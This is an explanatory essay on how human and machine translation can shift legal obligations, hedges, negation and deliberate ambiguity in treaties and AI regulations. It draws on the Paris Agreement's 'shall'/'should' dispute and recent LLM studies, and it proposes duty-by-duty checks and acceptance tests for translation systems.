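The difference between "shall" and "should" nearly prevented the adoption of the Paris Agreement. On 12 December 2015, the French presidency circulated its intended final text. Under Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by setting economy-wide targets to cut emissions, while developing countries "should continue enhancing" their efforts. The American delegation had expected "should" in both places and refused to accept the text. After hurried talks, a UN official read out the change from "shall" to "should" in a list of minor corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening.

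"Shall" would have made the Paris Agreement's economy-wide emission targets a legal obligation for developed countries. President Obama's government planned to join on the president's own authority, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, where the Republican majority opposed the agreement. The government's lawyers believed he could do this only if the agreement created no new binding emission targets. With "should" in the text, the United States joined in September 2016 without a Senate vote.

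The agreement still contains binding duties. Under Article 4.2 each country "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national plans, so a government must have a plan and publish it, though it has no legal duty to achieve the plan's targets. The bargain depended on using "shall" in some paragraphs and "should" in others, and a translation that uses one word for both loses that distinction.

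In the Chinese text of the Paris Agreement, which is as authentic as the English, "shall" in Article 4.2 is 应 and "should" in Article 4.4 is 应当. Someone used to Chinese statutes will read both as duties, and a program that does the same will translate Article 4.4 as "developed country Parties shall continue to take the lead", the wording that the United States refused. A current LLM will probably reproduce the authentic English of such a famous treaty, but it can't do that for a new declaration on AI that follows the same UN practice. In French, "shall continue" would normally be *continuent* and "should continue" *devraient continuer*, so a translator who reads the present tense as a description also loses the distinction.

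Neither "shall" nor "should" is the right translation of 应当 in every document. Whether a word creates an obligation depends on the type of document as well as the word itself, as the LaGrand case showed for "should" in a court order. For a UN text, the safest guide is an earlier treaty in the same series with authentic texts in both Chinese and English.

### Errors by human translators and by GPT-4

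Professional translators of Chinese law have trouble with these words as well. Duan compared the English translation of the contracts part of China's Civil Code with the UNIDROIT Principles, an international set of contract rules written in English. The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's legislature assembled the team that translated the Code. "Shall" appears 522 times in the translation's 526 articles on contracts, or about 152 times per 10,000 words, compared with 29 in the Principles.

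The translators turned 342 of the 369 occurrences of 应当 into "shall". Some of the other 27 are probably phrases such as 应当知道 ("should have known"), where the word describes what a reasonable person would have realised and imposes no duty. One more "shall" translates 应. The remaining 179 uses of "shall", about a third of the total, correspond to no modal verb in the Chinese. For example, the translators wrote "shall be applied" and "shall bear the liability" where the Chinese has the plain verbs 适用 ("apply") and 承担 ("bear"). Similar provisions in the English UNIDROIT Principles use "apply" and "is liable". The Chinese translation of the Principles also adds a modal verb, 应, where the English makes a party that negotiates in bad faith "liable for the losses".

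Duan treats the extra "shall"s as overuse, and most of them are only a problem of style, since a person who "shall bear the liability" and one who "is liable" owe the same money. But counting "shall" to count duties would give a figure far too high. Deleting all 179 would also be risky, because Chinese, like French, can impose a duty with a plain verb. Duan's list of common cases includes "shall be performed", which may well translate such a verb.

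A few of the translators' choices could affect someone's rights. In the Chinese, a party "has the right to" (有权) refuse to perform a contract before the other side does, but the English uses "may". The translators rendered nine uses of 有权 as "may" and one 无权 ("has no right to") as "may not", but wrote "have the right" or "be entitled to" everywhere else. Duan argues that a right is an enforceable entitlement, while "may" suggests a discretion that someone could limit or withdraw. The difference would matter more in a treaty on inspections than in a contract code, because "may" could leave unclear whether the host state has to let the inspectors in.

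"Should" and "must" each mark obligation once in the English text, both times in Article 791, on construction. The main structure of a project "must be completed by the contractor itself", where the Chinese has 必须. The same article forbids the client to split up a project that "should be completed by one contractor", where the Chinese has 应当. A client could argue from the English that the ban covers only projects for which a single contractor is advisable. Duan also suggests replacing some "shall"s with "must" according to the strength of the duty. That would be a mistake for Chinese statutes because, if 应当 and 必须 do not differ in substance, English readers would see degrees of obligation that the law does not contain.

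The best evidence on an LLM comes from Hong Kong, where courts work in both Chinese and English. *Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compares human translations of 50 judgments with translations by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and examines three kinds of modality shift.

- A shift of category changes the type of modality, for example from permission to possibility. If 可以 ("may", of a tenant who may end a lease) becomes "is able to", a right has become an ability.
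- A shift of value changes the strength, as when "must" becomes "should", or "probably" becomes "possibly".
- A shift of orientation changes whose view it is. "I think the witness was mistaken" presents a judgment as the speaker's own, while "it is likely that the witness was mistaken" presents it as a fact about the evidence.

GPT-4 kept the basic patterns of modality and mostly followed the norms of legal translation, but it produced more shifts than the human translators and used a narrower range of modal expressions. The narrower range could help in a regulation, where 应当 should be translated the same way in every article, but it is a disadvantage in a judgment, where a judge chooses deliberately between "may", "may well" and "is likely to".

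A shift is not always an error, because languages express certainty differently and translators sometimes have to change the form to keep the meaning. The human translations are not a perfect standard either. Su, Liu and Cheung (2023), in *Epistemic modality in translated and non-translated English court judgments of Hong Kong*, found that judgments written in English contain proportionally more expressions of likelihood and certainty than judgments translated from Chinese. They attribute some of the differences to the Chinese originals and the judges' ways of thinking, and some to translation itself. Human translators may therefore have weakened or dropped some of the judges' caution in the translations that were compared with GPT-4's.

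LLMs also use modal verbs differently from people when they write English from scratch. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human texts in several genres, from fiction to student essays, and included one set of answers from eleven models. The models used "should" and "have to" less than people did, but used "must" and "need to" about as often or more, depending on the genre. This is weak evidence about translation, where the source text limits the choice of words. Much of the human writing was also informal, and the models' rates were normal compared with published books. Still, the findings are one more reason to check whether a program has kept each "should" when translating into English.

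### Comparing a text duty by duty

A search for "shall" and "should" will miss duties that French states in the present tense and any Chinese 应当 that the translator dropped. A better method is to list every duty in the source and in the translation, then compare the lists. The Institutional Grammar Tool, a scheme from political science, breaks a rule down into the actor it applies to, the modal verb, the action, the condition and the penalty. *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to tell real duties from sentences such as "This Decision shall enter into force on the date of its adoption", which requires nothing of anyone. The penalty is often in a separate article, so lists for checking a translation need columns only for the first four parts.

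Under Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, a provider (提供者) that discovers illegal content 应当 promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. A single 应当 governs all of these actions. A program might translate the article like this: "Where a provider discovers illegal content, it shall promptly stop generating and transmitting the content and remove it. Corrective measures include further training of the model, and reports go to the competent authorities."

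| Text | Actor | Modality | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Provider | 应当 | Stop generating and transmitting the content; remove it | On discovering illegal content |
| English | Provider | shall | Stop generating and transmitting the content; remove it | On discovering illegal content |
| Chinese | Provider | 应当, carried over | Correct the problem, for example by further training | On discovering illegal content |
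| English | None | None | "Corrective measures include further training" | Unclear |
| Chinese | Provider | 应当, carried over | Report to the authorities | On discovering illegal content |
| English | None | None | "Reports go to the competent authorities" | Unclear |

The English is fluent and mentions every action, so a reviewer reading quickly would probably pass it. The table has two empty cells in the actor column and two in the modality column. A company relying on this translation might not realise that it has to send the report itself.

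The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Write down what each mark of obligation means in this type of document, including the forms without a modal verb. A table like the one for English, French and Chinese above is a starting point. For EU laws, the note should add that "should" in the introductory recitals gives the reasons for a rule and is not a recommendation.
2. List the duties, prohibitions and permissions in the source text, with a separate row for each action. Put "none" where the text names no actor.
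3. Have someone else make the same list from the translation without seeing the first list. A person who already knows what the clause ought to say will tend to find it there.
4. Count the rows. Different totals usually mean that the translation has dropped, merged or invented a duty.
5. Compare the modality column using a fixed set of labels: duty, prohibition, recommendation, permission, possibility, and statement of fact. The words themselves don't matter at this stage, so "must" in a British act and *prennent* in a French one both count as duties.
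6. Compare actors, actions and conditions. Go back to the source for every difference, and add the cause to the list from step 1 if it is likely to recur.

Some clauses need more than one row. A rule that a company may close a complaint only with the customer's consent permits closing it with consent and prohibits closing it without. A translation that omits "only" keeps the permission but loses the prohibition. Conditions can also be hard to collect because, as Brandsma and colleagues observe, EU laws often put the main duty in one sentence and the conditions in the next.

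Listing duties takes time. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report that an experienced person can turn four or five pages of legislation a day into formal logic. At that rate, formalizing the AI Act, 144 pages in the Official Journal, would take about a month for each language. A four-column list is much less work, but few offices would make one for an entire act if they only needed to quote a few articles.

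### Using language models to list duties

LLMs could do much of this work if they reliably recognised duties. Two studies from June 2025 seem to disagree about whether they do.

Horner and colleagues tested models on the complaint-handling rules of an Australian telecommunications code. The models had to convert each provision into a logical rule with conditions on the left and a conclusion on the right, marked [O] for an obligation, [P] for a permission or [F] for a prohibition. For example, "a supplier may close a complaint if the consumer consents" becomes:

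complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close complaint

Experts had already written 52 such rules for the same provisions. In the reported comparison, every conclusion the models produced had the right label, whereas an older program that did not use an LLM got 47 out of 49 right. The models did worse on complete rules. OpenAI's o3, given instructions and three examples, produced a rule with the right conclusion for 44 of the experts' 52. The conditions were also right in only 36 of these, and no other set-up did better. In one case a model listed the four situations in which a company may close a complaint but left out the general ban on closing it.

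The perfect score on labels covers only the rules that the models produced, so it does not reflect any duties they left out. Some apparent failures were also correct rules that the experts had not written down. The experts would not have matched one another perfectly either. In an earlier experiment that Horner and colleagues describe, three experienced people independently formalised the same parts of an Australian copyright law, and only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on common terms, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. That is a good reason to agree on the labels in step 1 before anyone starts listing.

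Park, Lee and Choi (2025) reached a much less favourable result in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. They took everyday sentences from a collection in which people have real duties, such as a father updating his children's emergency contacts at school, and from another in which they have none. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to each sentence. People and GPT-4o rated how strongly the sentences expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5.

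| Sentences | Modal verb | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real duty | No | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Real duty | Yes | 4.17 | 4.95 |
| No duty | No | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| No duty | Yes | 3.33 | 4.90 |

The modal verb influenced people too, but it almost completely determined GPT-4o's answer. The model found an obligation nearly everywhere a modal verb appeared and almost nowhere else, even where people saw a clear duty. In a yes-or-no version of the test, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the real duties that had no modal verb. Park and colleagues concentrate on the false alarms, but the missed duties are the greater danger for a translation checker, because French laws contain many duties without modal verbs.

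Part of the effect comes from the wording of the question. Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was "deontic", and a linguist could reasonably answer yes to "You should take an umbrella", since it gives advice. When they asked whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models raised almost no false alarms, but the remaining models still raised them.

The two results are compatible if the models rely heavily on the modal verb. The Australian code introduces its lists of duties with "A Supplier must take the following actions", so the modal verb and the duty nearly always appear together, and a model that follows the verb gets the label right. Park and colleagues deliberately separated the two, and relying on the verb then produced the wrong answer. Horner and colleagues also gave their models worked examples, and with an early version of their instructions,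 a model turned a permission into an obligation.

Examples helped in the other study too. Without them, six models wrongly found a duty in an average of 88% of sentences that had a modal verb but no duty. Giving the models two examples of real duties and two of modal verbs that impose no duty cut this to 41%, and also asking them to reason cut it to 28%. The models still recognised about 95% of the real duties. These figures cover only sentences with modal verbs, so they don't show whether examples also help a model find duties expressed without one. Park and colleagues tested only English, and both studies used models that are now more than a year old. Current models may depend less on the modal verb, but an office should assume that they still depend on it until it has tested them on its own texts.

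An LLM is therefore most useful when both languages mark duties explicitly, as in a comparison of an English treaty with a Chinese statute. For a French law, the instructions should state that the present tense imposes a duty when the subject is a person or body that can act. They should include one example each of this use, of a "shall" that binds nobody, and of "only". Such instructions are likely to help, as human-written rules did in the tests by Zouhar and colleagues. They should also ask a concrete question, such as "Who would break this rule, and by doing what?", which is harder to answer from the modal verb alone than "Is this an obligation?"

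The model should be given the text a few articles at a time. When Horner and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 all the provisions at once, it wrote 31 rules instead of 47 because it merged duties that belonged in separate rows. The number of rules that fully matched the experts' fell from 31 to 23. Their models also gave varying answers to identical requests, even at the lowest randomness setting, so a second run can reveal duties the first missed.

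Many differences between two machine-made lists will come from errors in the listing, not the translation. If a model gets 69% of the rules completely right in each language, and its mistakes in the two languages are independent, it will get both versions right for only about 48% of the rules (0.69 × 0.69). The true figure is probably higher, because a model is likely to make mistakes on the same difficult clauses in both languages. A checker should still expect many false alarms, most of them in the conditions column.

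Clauses missing from both lists are more worrying because nothing draws attention to them. A reader can find them by going through the source text with the list alongside and marking every sentence that has no row. Most of these sentences will be definitions, dates and statements of purpose. The few that are duties will probably lack a modal verb, and the reader should compare their translation with the original word by word.

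## Checking hedges, conditions and deliberate ambiguity

A translation can keep every "shall" and still change what a rule requires, because much of what limits a duty is in the words around the verb. These include hedges such as "where appropriate", exceptions, negatives, and small words such as "and", "or" and "only". The conditions column in a list of duties will catch such changes only if the checker records what each phrase limits as well as the phrase itself.

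For example, a rule on AI testing might read: "Developers shall, where feasible, test every high-risk model before release and after each major update, except models used only for research."

| Change in translation | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge dropped | "Developers shall test every high-risk model …" | A developer with no means of testing a model now breaks the rule |
| Hedge moved | "… before release and, where feasible, after each major update" | Testing before release becomes unconditional |
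| Hedge replaced | "Developers shall, where appropriate, test …" | A developer can skip an easy test by judging it unnecessary |
| "And" becomes "or" | "… before release or after each major update" | A developer can release a model untested |
| "Only" dropped | "… except models used for research" | A commercial model with one university customer is exempt |

Dropping or moving the hedge makes the rule stricter than its drafters intended, while the other changes leave it with almost no force. A search for modal verbs would not catch any of these changes. Real rules depend on such phrases too. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers' methods of marking AI-generated content to be effective and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible".

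"Best efforts" needs particular care because it changes what counts as a breach. A developer that "shall prevent" the theft of a model breaks the rule if a thief succeeds, while one that "shall use best efforts to prevent" it breaks the rule only by not trying hard enough. If a translator simplifies the second wording to "shall ensure that no theft occurs", any theft puts the developer in breach, however hard it tried to prevent it.

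Negatives and "only" cause trouble because languages express them differently. German *müssen nicht* looks like "must not" but means "need not", so a literal translation turns an exemption into a ban. French *ne … que* means "only", and a translator who overlooks the *que* will probably produce a ban. *Tous les modèles ne sont pas soumis à cette règle* normally means that not all models fall under the rule, but a word-for-word translation exempts them all. The Chinese sentences 只有通过测试才可发布 (release is allowed only if the model passes the test) and 只要通过测试就可发布 (passing the test is enough) differ by two characters. Under the first, a regulator could impose further conditions.

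The best check is to apply the source and the translation to the same concrete cases. For the testing rule, these might be a developer without test equipment, a model that has just had a major update, and a commercial model with a university customer. One person decides from the source whether the duty applies, and another decides from the translation alone. Any difference in their answers points to the phrase that changed. This takes several minutes a clause, so it suits clauses that someone will sign, quote or act on.

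### Tests of negation and the lack of tests for hedges

Researchers have tested negation more than hedges or exceptions. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) reported that negation lowered the quality of NMT output and that standard test sets contained few negative sentences, so ordinary scores barely reflected the problem. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported, from manual checks, that negation was translated correctly 95.7% of the time from English into German, 94.8% from German into English, 93.4% from English into Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese into English. The main error was leaving the negative out, which is also the fault in the definition of biometric categorisation in the German text of the AI Act.

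LLMs now do much better, at least on simple sentences. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on short sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight." The models kept nearly every negative when translating between English and French, Vietnamese or Chinese. For Chinese, a search for negative words found none in 49 of 600 English translations, but 44 of those expressed the negative in another way, such as "unclear" for "not clear", which leaves five possible errors. The models also kept nearly every negative in 216 longer sentences.

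Legal text is harder than the sentences Nguyen and colleagues used. They chose one plain negative in each language and left out sentences where the scope of the negation was unclear. They also excluded the Chinese negative 未 from their short sentences. It is common in regulations, often as half of a double negative, as in 未经安全评估不得发布 ("no release without a safety assessment").

Another of their experiments helps explain why a lost negative is hard to notice. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes negative sentences from positive ones. Adding or subtracting this pattern during translation usually reversed the meaning of the output but left the rest of the sentence much the same. Readers therefore can't rely on the other words to reveal the error.

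There appears to be no comparable test of how NMT systems or LLMs translate hedges, conditions and exceptions. The Arabic translation in which Gemini weakened "grave concern" to "concern" is a single example, and the study of GPT-4 on Hong Kong judgments measured modality in general. A dropped hedge is a kind of omission, and *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of LLM translations of Buddhist texts from Pali, found that omissions and cut-off passages were the most common major errors. The major errors also included reversed negatives. The audit's figures come from translations picked as outliers, so they don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary output.

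The nearest evidence on hedges comes from paraphrasing within English, not translation. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs paraphrase 397 sentences on scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. An LLM judge compared how certain each paraphrase sounded with how certain the original did. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology ones, depending on the model. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the paraphrase presented it as the actual explanation.

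Translation probably distorts certainty less than paraphrasing does, because a paraphraser has to look for new words while a translator can usually match "may" with *peut*. How certain a sentence sounds also depends partly on the reader, and the people who checked the judge's work agreed with one another only weakly. But the errors accumulated with repeated paraphrasing, and a small Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A Chinese text translated into French through English could drift in the same way, so each translation should start from the original.

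Belem and colleagues also found that instructions reduced the changes but did not stop them. Setting a model to always pick the most probable word, which an office might do for consistency, made the changes more frequent.

### Words for likelihood in different languages

Even a careful human translation of a certainty word may not mean the same thing to its readers as the original. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022), native speakers translated 18 English expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", into French, German, Mandarin and Arabic. Fifty speakers of each language, including English, then coloured tiles in a grid of 100 to show the chance that each expression conveyed. They gave several translations a much higher or lower chance than the English. Agreement was best near the top and bottom of the scale and worse in the middle,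 where "likely" belongs. For "likely", the translators chose *possible* in French, *möglich* in German and 或许 ("perhaps") in Mandarin, all of which sound weaker.

The translation of a probability word matters when that word triggers a duty. A rule might require companies to report any fault "likely to cause serious harm". If the Chinese version has 可能造成严重危害, many readers will take the duty to cover any fault that could cause such harm, which widens it. Similar differences have arisen with real rules. In research that Rakotondravony and colleagues cite, German accountants gave the probability terms in international accounting standards significantly lower values than American accountants did. Drafters can avoid the problem by using a number, if they can agree on one.

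*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave estimates that matched people's for some English probability words but not others. The models' estimates also differed from people's in Chinese contexts.

### How certain models sound, and how far people rely on them

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied the phrases models use to express certainty or uncertainty and how readers respond to them. They put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in each of five languages. The instructions included ten sample answers, half certain and half uncertain, to get the models to add such phrases to their own answers. Annotators sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak ("I think"), moderate ("it is most likely") and strong ("I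 am 100% sure"). Classifiers trained on those judgments sorted the Llama models' phrases.

In the second part, bilingual people saw the opening of an answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's…", and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up. The French, German and Japanese groups had 45 people each, and each person answered 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. Mandarin was left out because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

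| Language | How certain GPT-4o sounded | Strong phrases that came with a wrong answer | How often readers relied on strong phrases | Chance of relying on a wrong answer with a strong phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42% strong | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 91% moderate or strong | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 53% strong | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 59% weak | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 80% strong | 18% | Not tested | Not tested |

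The last column is the product of the previous two. The smaller Llama model did much worse. When it used a strong phrase, its answer was wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but the bilingual readers relied more on phrases of every strength in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges did not protect them.

The findings about the models are only loosely relevant to translation, because a model answering a question chooses its own phrase, while a translator works from one in the source text. The error rates therefore do not show how often a model mistranslates a hedge. A model that favours strong phrases in Mandarin might also favour them when it translates into Mandarin, but Rathi and colleagues did not test this.

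The findings about readers are more useful, because people who read translations see the same phrases. The same person gave different weight to similar phrases in two languages, so a correct Japanese translation of "we believe" may make a reader less cautious than the English does. People also relied more on plain answers, which had no certainty phrase, than on answers that expressed strong certainty. If official texts have the same effect, a translation that drops "may" from "the system may fail" misleads its reader more than one that uses a slightly stronger word. These findings don't apply to "where appropriate", which limits a duty rather than a belief.

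### Ambiguity in the Security Council's resolutions on Syria

A hedge has a meaning that a translator can try to reproduce, whereas drafters use deliberate ambiguity to avoid settling on one. Martín de la Rosa and Domínguez Romero (2019), in *A modality-based approach to the United Nations Security Council's ambiguous positioning*, looked for such ambiguity in the modal verbs of 21 resolutions on the Syrian war, adopted from 2012 to 2018. They expected firm language in the preambles, which give the background, and tentative language in the operative paragraphs, where Council members have to agree on what to do.

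"Could", "would" and "may" expressed possibility 26 times in the operative paragraphs and only 7 times in the preambles, which are almost as long. "Must" appeared 6 times in the operative paragraphs and 19 times in the preambles. In resolution 2139 of 2014, the Council stressed that some violations in Syria "may amount to war crimes". Martín de la Rosa and Domínguez Romero argue that such wording let governments with conflicting interests accept the same text and each read it to its own advantage.

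The counts support only part of this. The operative paragraphs also have more verbs of obligation, about 3.1 per thousand words against 2.3 in the preambles. "May" also has an innocent explanation, since the Council is not a court and whether an attack is a war crime depends on facts that a trial would have to establish. The study covers only English texts and infers the Council's intentions from the wording, without using negotiating records.

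The same resolutions contain a clearer case. Resolution 2118 of 2013 endorsed the Geneva Communiqué, a plan for a transitional government in Syria. The new body "could include members of the present Government and the opposition and other groups", and the parties were to form it by "mutual consent". The plan did not say whether President Assad could take part. The United States and Russia both accepted this text at the Geneva meeting in June 2012, but they then interpreted it differently. The US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, said that Assad would never pass the test of mutual consent, while Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denied that the text excluded anyone.

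A translator could upset this balance by rendering "mutual consent" as 双方同意 ("consent of both sides") instead of 相互同意. 双方同意 is a very common phrase, but it implies two parties, and the communiqué also mentions "other groups". Someone could then argue from the Chinese text that those groups had no say.

Martín de la Rosa and Domínguez Romero cite research by Linos and Pegram, who found that vague terms, options and caveats make it harder to judge whether a state has kept an agreement, and that states are more likely to comply when the language is firm. This is a good reason for negotiators to write more clearly, but it does not authorize a translator to clarify the text for them.

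### How a system settles an ambiguity

Translation research usually treats ambiguity as something to remove. *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (2024), for instance, concerns choosing the right word among several from the context, such as the Farsi word for a particular kind of date. That aim suits a cookbook, but a translation of the Geneva Communiqué should preserve the text's deliberate ambiguity.

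In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 English translations of each of a set of Chinese phrases with two readings, using several Qwen models. The phrase 保护主人的猫, for example, can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The basic version of Qwen3-8B gave the first reading 36% of the time and the second 46%. The version further trained to follow instructions, which is the kind people normally use, gave the first reading every time. The equivalent version of the larger Qwen3-14B always gave the second.

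Grammar can also make a regulation ambiguous. The Chinese phrase 高风险系统的提供者和部署者 normally means "providers and deployers of high-risk systems", but it can also mean "providers of high-risk systems, and deployers". On the second reading, a duty would fall on deployers of every AI system. A fluent English translation will give one reading with no sign of the other.

Repeating a translation with the same model is a poor test for ambiguity, since it may give the same answer 50 times. Comparing two different models is better, but they can agree and still miss a reading. For example, 保护的是弱者 can mean "it protects the weak" or "it's the weak who protect it". All eight Qwen versions compared chose the first reading at least 92% of the time and never produced the second.

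Asking a model directly whether a phrase is ambiguous doesn't work well either. When Mo and colleagues put this question to twelve Gemma and Qwen models, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers, accuracy on their main test set ranged from 43% to 63%. Reasoning first made the answers more balanced, but Qwen3-32B sometimes listed both readings and then discarded one because it seemed less natural, which is the wrong thing to do with a diplomatic text. The phrases averaged about seven characters and had no context, and the models were fairly small, so a large current model given a whole treaty would probably do better.

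### When to keep, flag or resolve an ambiguity

The United Nations expects its translators to consult one another and outside experts about difficult wording. An office that uses AI translation needs its own rules for handling such wording, and those below would be a reasonable start.

| Action | When | Instruction to the model | Rule for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The target language has wording with the same readings | "Do not add an actor, number, date or condition that the source lacks. Leave open wording open." | Someone who has not seen the source lists the possible readings of the translation, and the list must match the source's |
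| Flag | The target language forces a choice, or nobody knows whether the ambiguity is deliberate | "Translate the clause, then list every other reading and quote the source words. Keep readings that seem less natural." | A reader of the source language checks each note, and open notes stay with the clause whenever someone quotes it |
| Resolve | A definition, another authentic text or the drafter settles the meaning | "Choose one reading only if you can quote the passage that settles it. Quote the passage." | Check the passage, and flag the clause if the passage doesn't settle the question |

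A working translation should flag ambiguities by default. Nobody outside the talks can be sure that an ambiguity is deliberate, but it is more likely to be if the phrase survived several drafts, an earlier text was clearer, or the parties describe the clause differently in public. An analyst can still tell a minister which reading is more likely, but that judgment should go in the briefing, not the translation.

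Models will also flag many harmless phrases, so it helps to limit the notes to who must act, what the duty covers, when it applies, and which words a hedge or "only" modifies. Reviewers should not rank the notes by how confident they sound, because Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models and found that the confidence behind a phrase such as "I think" varied from one task to another.

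### Ambiguity that cannot survive translation

Some ambiguities cannot be kept in translation, whether a person or an AI does the translating. Chinese nouns usually have no plural or article, so 企业应提交报告 could refer to one or more companies and one or more reports, but an English translator has to choose. Mo and colleagues point out that an unclear pronoun can often stay unclear in English, but many of their other phrases need a different English sentence for each reading.

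A famous example in diplomacy is Security Council resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 war in the Middle East. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Its British sponsors deliberately left out "the" and "all" so that the text would not settle how far Israel had to withdraw. French had no short phrase that was equally open. The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which most readers take as "from the occupied territories", while *de territoires occupés* would have suggested only some of them.

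This objection is correct about single sentences, and it means that translators cannot always follow the instruction to "leave open wording open". It does not justify choosing a reading silently. For an authentic text, the negotiators should make the choice themselves or accept that their texts will differ. The disagreement over resolution 242 has lasted partly because each side can cite the version that suits it, much as Washington and Beijing do with "acknowledges" and 承认. The ambiguity survives in the difference between the two texts, even though each is clearer on its own than the negotiators wanted.

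The reader of a working translation doesn't have that second text. If the English uses "companies" where the Chinese could mean one company, only a note beside the sentence can preserve the other reading.

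## Testing a system before relying on it

The checks so far look for errors in a single translation. An office that will translate hundreds of texts with the same system also needs to know how often the system makes such errors, which it can measure with an acceptance test. The office runs a fixed set of texts through the system, reviewers count the errors, and the system passes or fails under a rule the office set beforehand. Most published scoring methods come from the translation industry or from research on general text. They can rank translations by overall quality, but they can still give nearly full marks to a translation that turns a duty into advice.

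### MQM scores

Under MQM, the scheme that Elsayed applied to Arabic captions, each error costs penalty points according to its severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the default values as 0 for a neutral change, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The basic score is what remains after the penalties:

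score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ words in the text)

Suppose a 1,000-word translation has a single error, "Developers should report a serious incident" where the source has "shall".

| Severity the reviewer chooses | Points | Score | Pass mark of 99.5 | Pass mark of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 99.9 | Pass | Pass |
| Major | 5 | 99.5 | Pass | Pass |
| Critical | 25 | 97.5 | Fail | Fail |

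Lommel and colleagues use 99 as a typical pass mark and suggest that a buyer of legal translation might set 99.5. They define a major error as one that seriously harms a text's reliability or use, for example by significantly changing its meaning. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. One weakened verb in a thousand words seems closer to a major error, so a careful reviewer could well classify it that way, and the translation would pass with exactly the minimum score of 99.5.

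Calling the error critical helps only in a short text. In a 5,000-word regulation, 25 penalty points lower the score by half a percentage point, to 99.5 again. Some schemes also give a critical error only 10 points, as Elsayed did and as *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) recommends. Lommel and colleagues also describe a calibrated score, which stretches the narrow range near 100 to make it easier to read. If the pass mark of 85 is set at five points per 1,000 words, the translation with the "major" error scores 85 and still passes.

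The remedy is a separate rule, already common in the industry, that a single critical error fails a translation whatever its score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared results with and without this rule for LLM translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Six translations of one text had passing scores, between 87 and 94, but failed under the rule.

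An office that handles treaties should adopt this rule and state in writing, before the test, that any error that changes a commitment is critical. The MQM tutorial *Preliminary Stage* notes that the same error can be critical in one project and minor in another. Without a written definition, reviewers will probably apply different ones. A study of reviewers' severity ratings in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) of the European Association for Machine Translation found that unstable ratings come mainly from competing interpretations of severity and less from difficult examples.

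Some published versions of MQM are unsuitable for this purpose. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people evaluate machine translation, dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on the context. That is reasonable for comparing systems on general text, but it puts a weakened treaty obligation in the same class as any other real error. Transius, a research centre at the University of Geneva, has a scheme for international institutions that penalises a repeated error only once per text. This is fair to a translator who misunderstood one word, but a system that changed all forty uses of "shall" in a regulation to "should" would lose no more points than one that changed a single use. The scheme's treatment of context is still worth copying, because even a punctuation error can count as critical if it changes the meaning of a sensitive passage.

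### How many duties to check

For a treaty or regulation, the most useful figure is the share of duties that the system mistranslates. If that share is 1%, a text with 300 duties has about a 95% chance of containing at least one such error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

If the true error rate were 1%, reviewers who checked 300 duties would find no errors only about 5% of the time. So if they find none, the office can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when reviewers find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of duties checked.

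| Error rate to rule out | Duties to check without finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A system that translates 300 duties without a mistake may still have an error rate just under 1%, and it would then make at least one error in most texts with that many duties. The test is therefore useful for choosing a system and noticing when it gets worse, but every clause of an authentic text still needs to be checked. Small trials prove very little, because a system that gets 5% of duties wrong has a 36% chance of translating 20 of them without a mistake.

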